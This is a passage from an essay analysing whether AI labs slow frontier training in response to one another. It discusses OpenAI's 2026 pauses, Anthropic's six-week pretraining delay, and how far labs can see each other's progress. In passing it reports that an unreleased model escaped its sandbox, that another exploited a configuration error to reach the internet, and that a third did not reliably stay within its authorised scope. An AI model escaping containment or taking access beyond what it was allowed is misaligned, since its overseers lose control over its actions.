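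The accord, which several labs signed in September, sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to leave the race unchanged. The accord's terms fit models in which labs readily accept rules that let every lab keep its place in the race. But a government that wanted a quick voluntary agreement might also have settled for these terms.

### Pauses after a lab's own accidents

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026). That month it also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed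 within its authorised scope, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

These decisions fit the stopping rule for a single lab. An accident raises the lab's estimate of the hazard, and the lab pauses until better safeguards reduce the hazard. The rule applies even to a lab with no rivals, so the pauses are weak evidence about whether labs respond to each other. OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons to act, since customers, courts and regulators can punish a company whose models break into other people's computers.

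OpenAI's September training pause, which gave rivals a chance to respond, lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, during the pause. That release doesn't show how fast Anthropic was training its next model, because a lab finishes most of a model's training before releasing it. Anthropic also had little reason to expect lasting restraint from an 11-day pause that OpenAI was forced into by its own accident.

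### A delay without an accident

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November is better evidence of voluntary restraint. The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to improve alignment and better protect the model against theft. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

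Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Amodei still opposes stopping altogether, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable," and argues for slowing down enough to develop AI safely (Associated Press, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, WPXI).

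A voluntary delay by Anthropic could fit either of two situations in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Anthropic may consider the hazard so high that slowing down is in its interest whatever its rivals do. Or it may have a lead and expect its rivals to slow down too once they catch up. It may also have delayed for private benefits, since better security protects its most valuable asset from theft.

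Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is more sceptical and argues that the announcement was mainly good publicity. Anthropic had listed on the stock market on 19 November, and its October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Meanwhile, the company kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem to regard the delay as a serious loss. But the shares also joined a major index that day, which forced some funds to buy them.

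OpenAI responded the same day with a proposal. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with new safeguards before each increase. Two days later, OpenAI made its Astra models available to more developers and businesses, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. Wider access to existing models doesn't show whether OpenAI is training new ones more slowly.

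The public record so far contains promises to slow down together and pauses by single labs, but none of these reports describes a lab that slowed its training because a rival had paused. Two days is too short to rule out a later response to Anthropic, and a lab could also slow down without announcing it.

### How much can rivals see?

In practice, labs' monitoring of each other is far from perfect, because they mostly rely on each other's announcements. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it begins. The prospectus adds some credibility, because a company can face legal penalties for false statements to investors, but rivals still can't use it to check the dates.

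News can also be late. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, but Reuters and Radar Digital did not report it until 24 October. A rival that had paused in response and relied on such reports would have stayed paused for more than three weeks after OpenAI resumed.

Evaluators have begun to provide some of the missing information. METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It published the estimate a few weeks before Anthropic announced the delay. The estimate covers a period that began long before Amodei's September essay, so it doesn't show that he broke his word. METR's work shows that outsiders can measure a lab's speed if the lab gives them access, although one estimate of a year's progress is far from continuous monitoring.

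Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. If a lab kept a model completely secret for those four months, the delay would be too long for labs to keep a slower pace at a hazard of 0.75 but short enough at 0.9, using the earlier example from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* with a year as the unit of time. To verify a pause, rivals would need to know when large training runs start and stop, and none of the four assignments that ITPro describes includes telling them.
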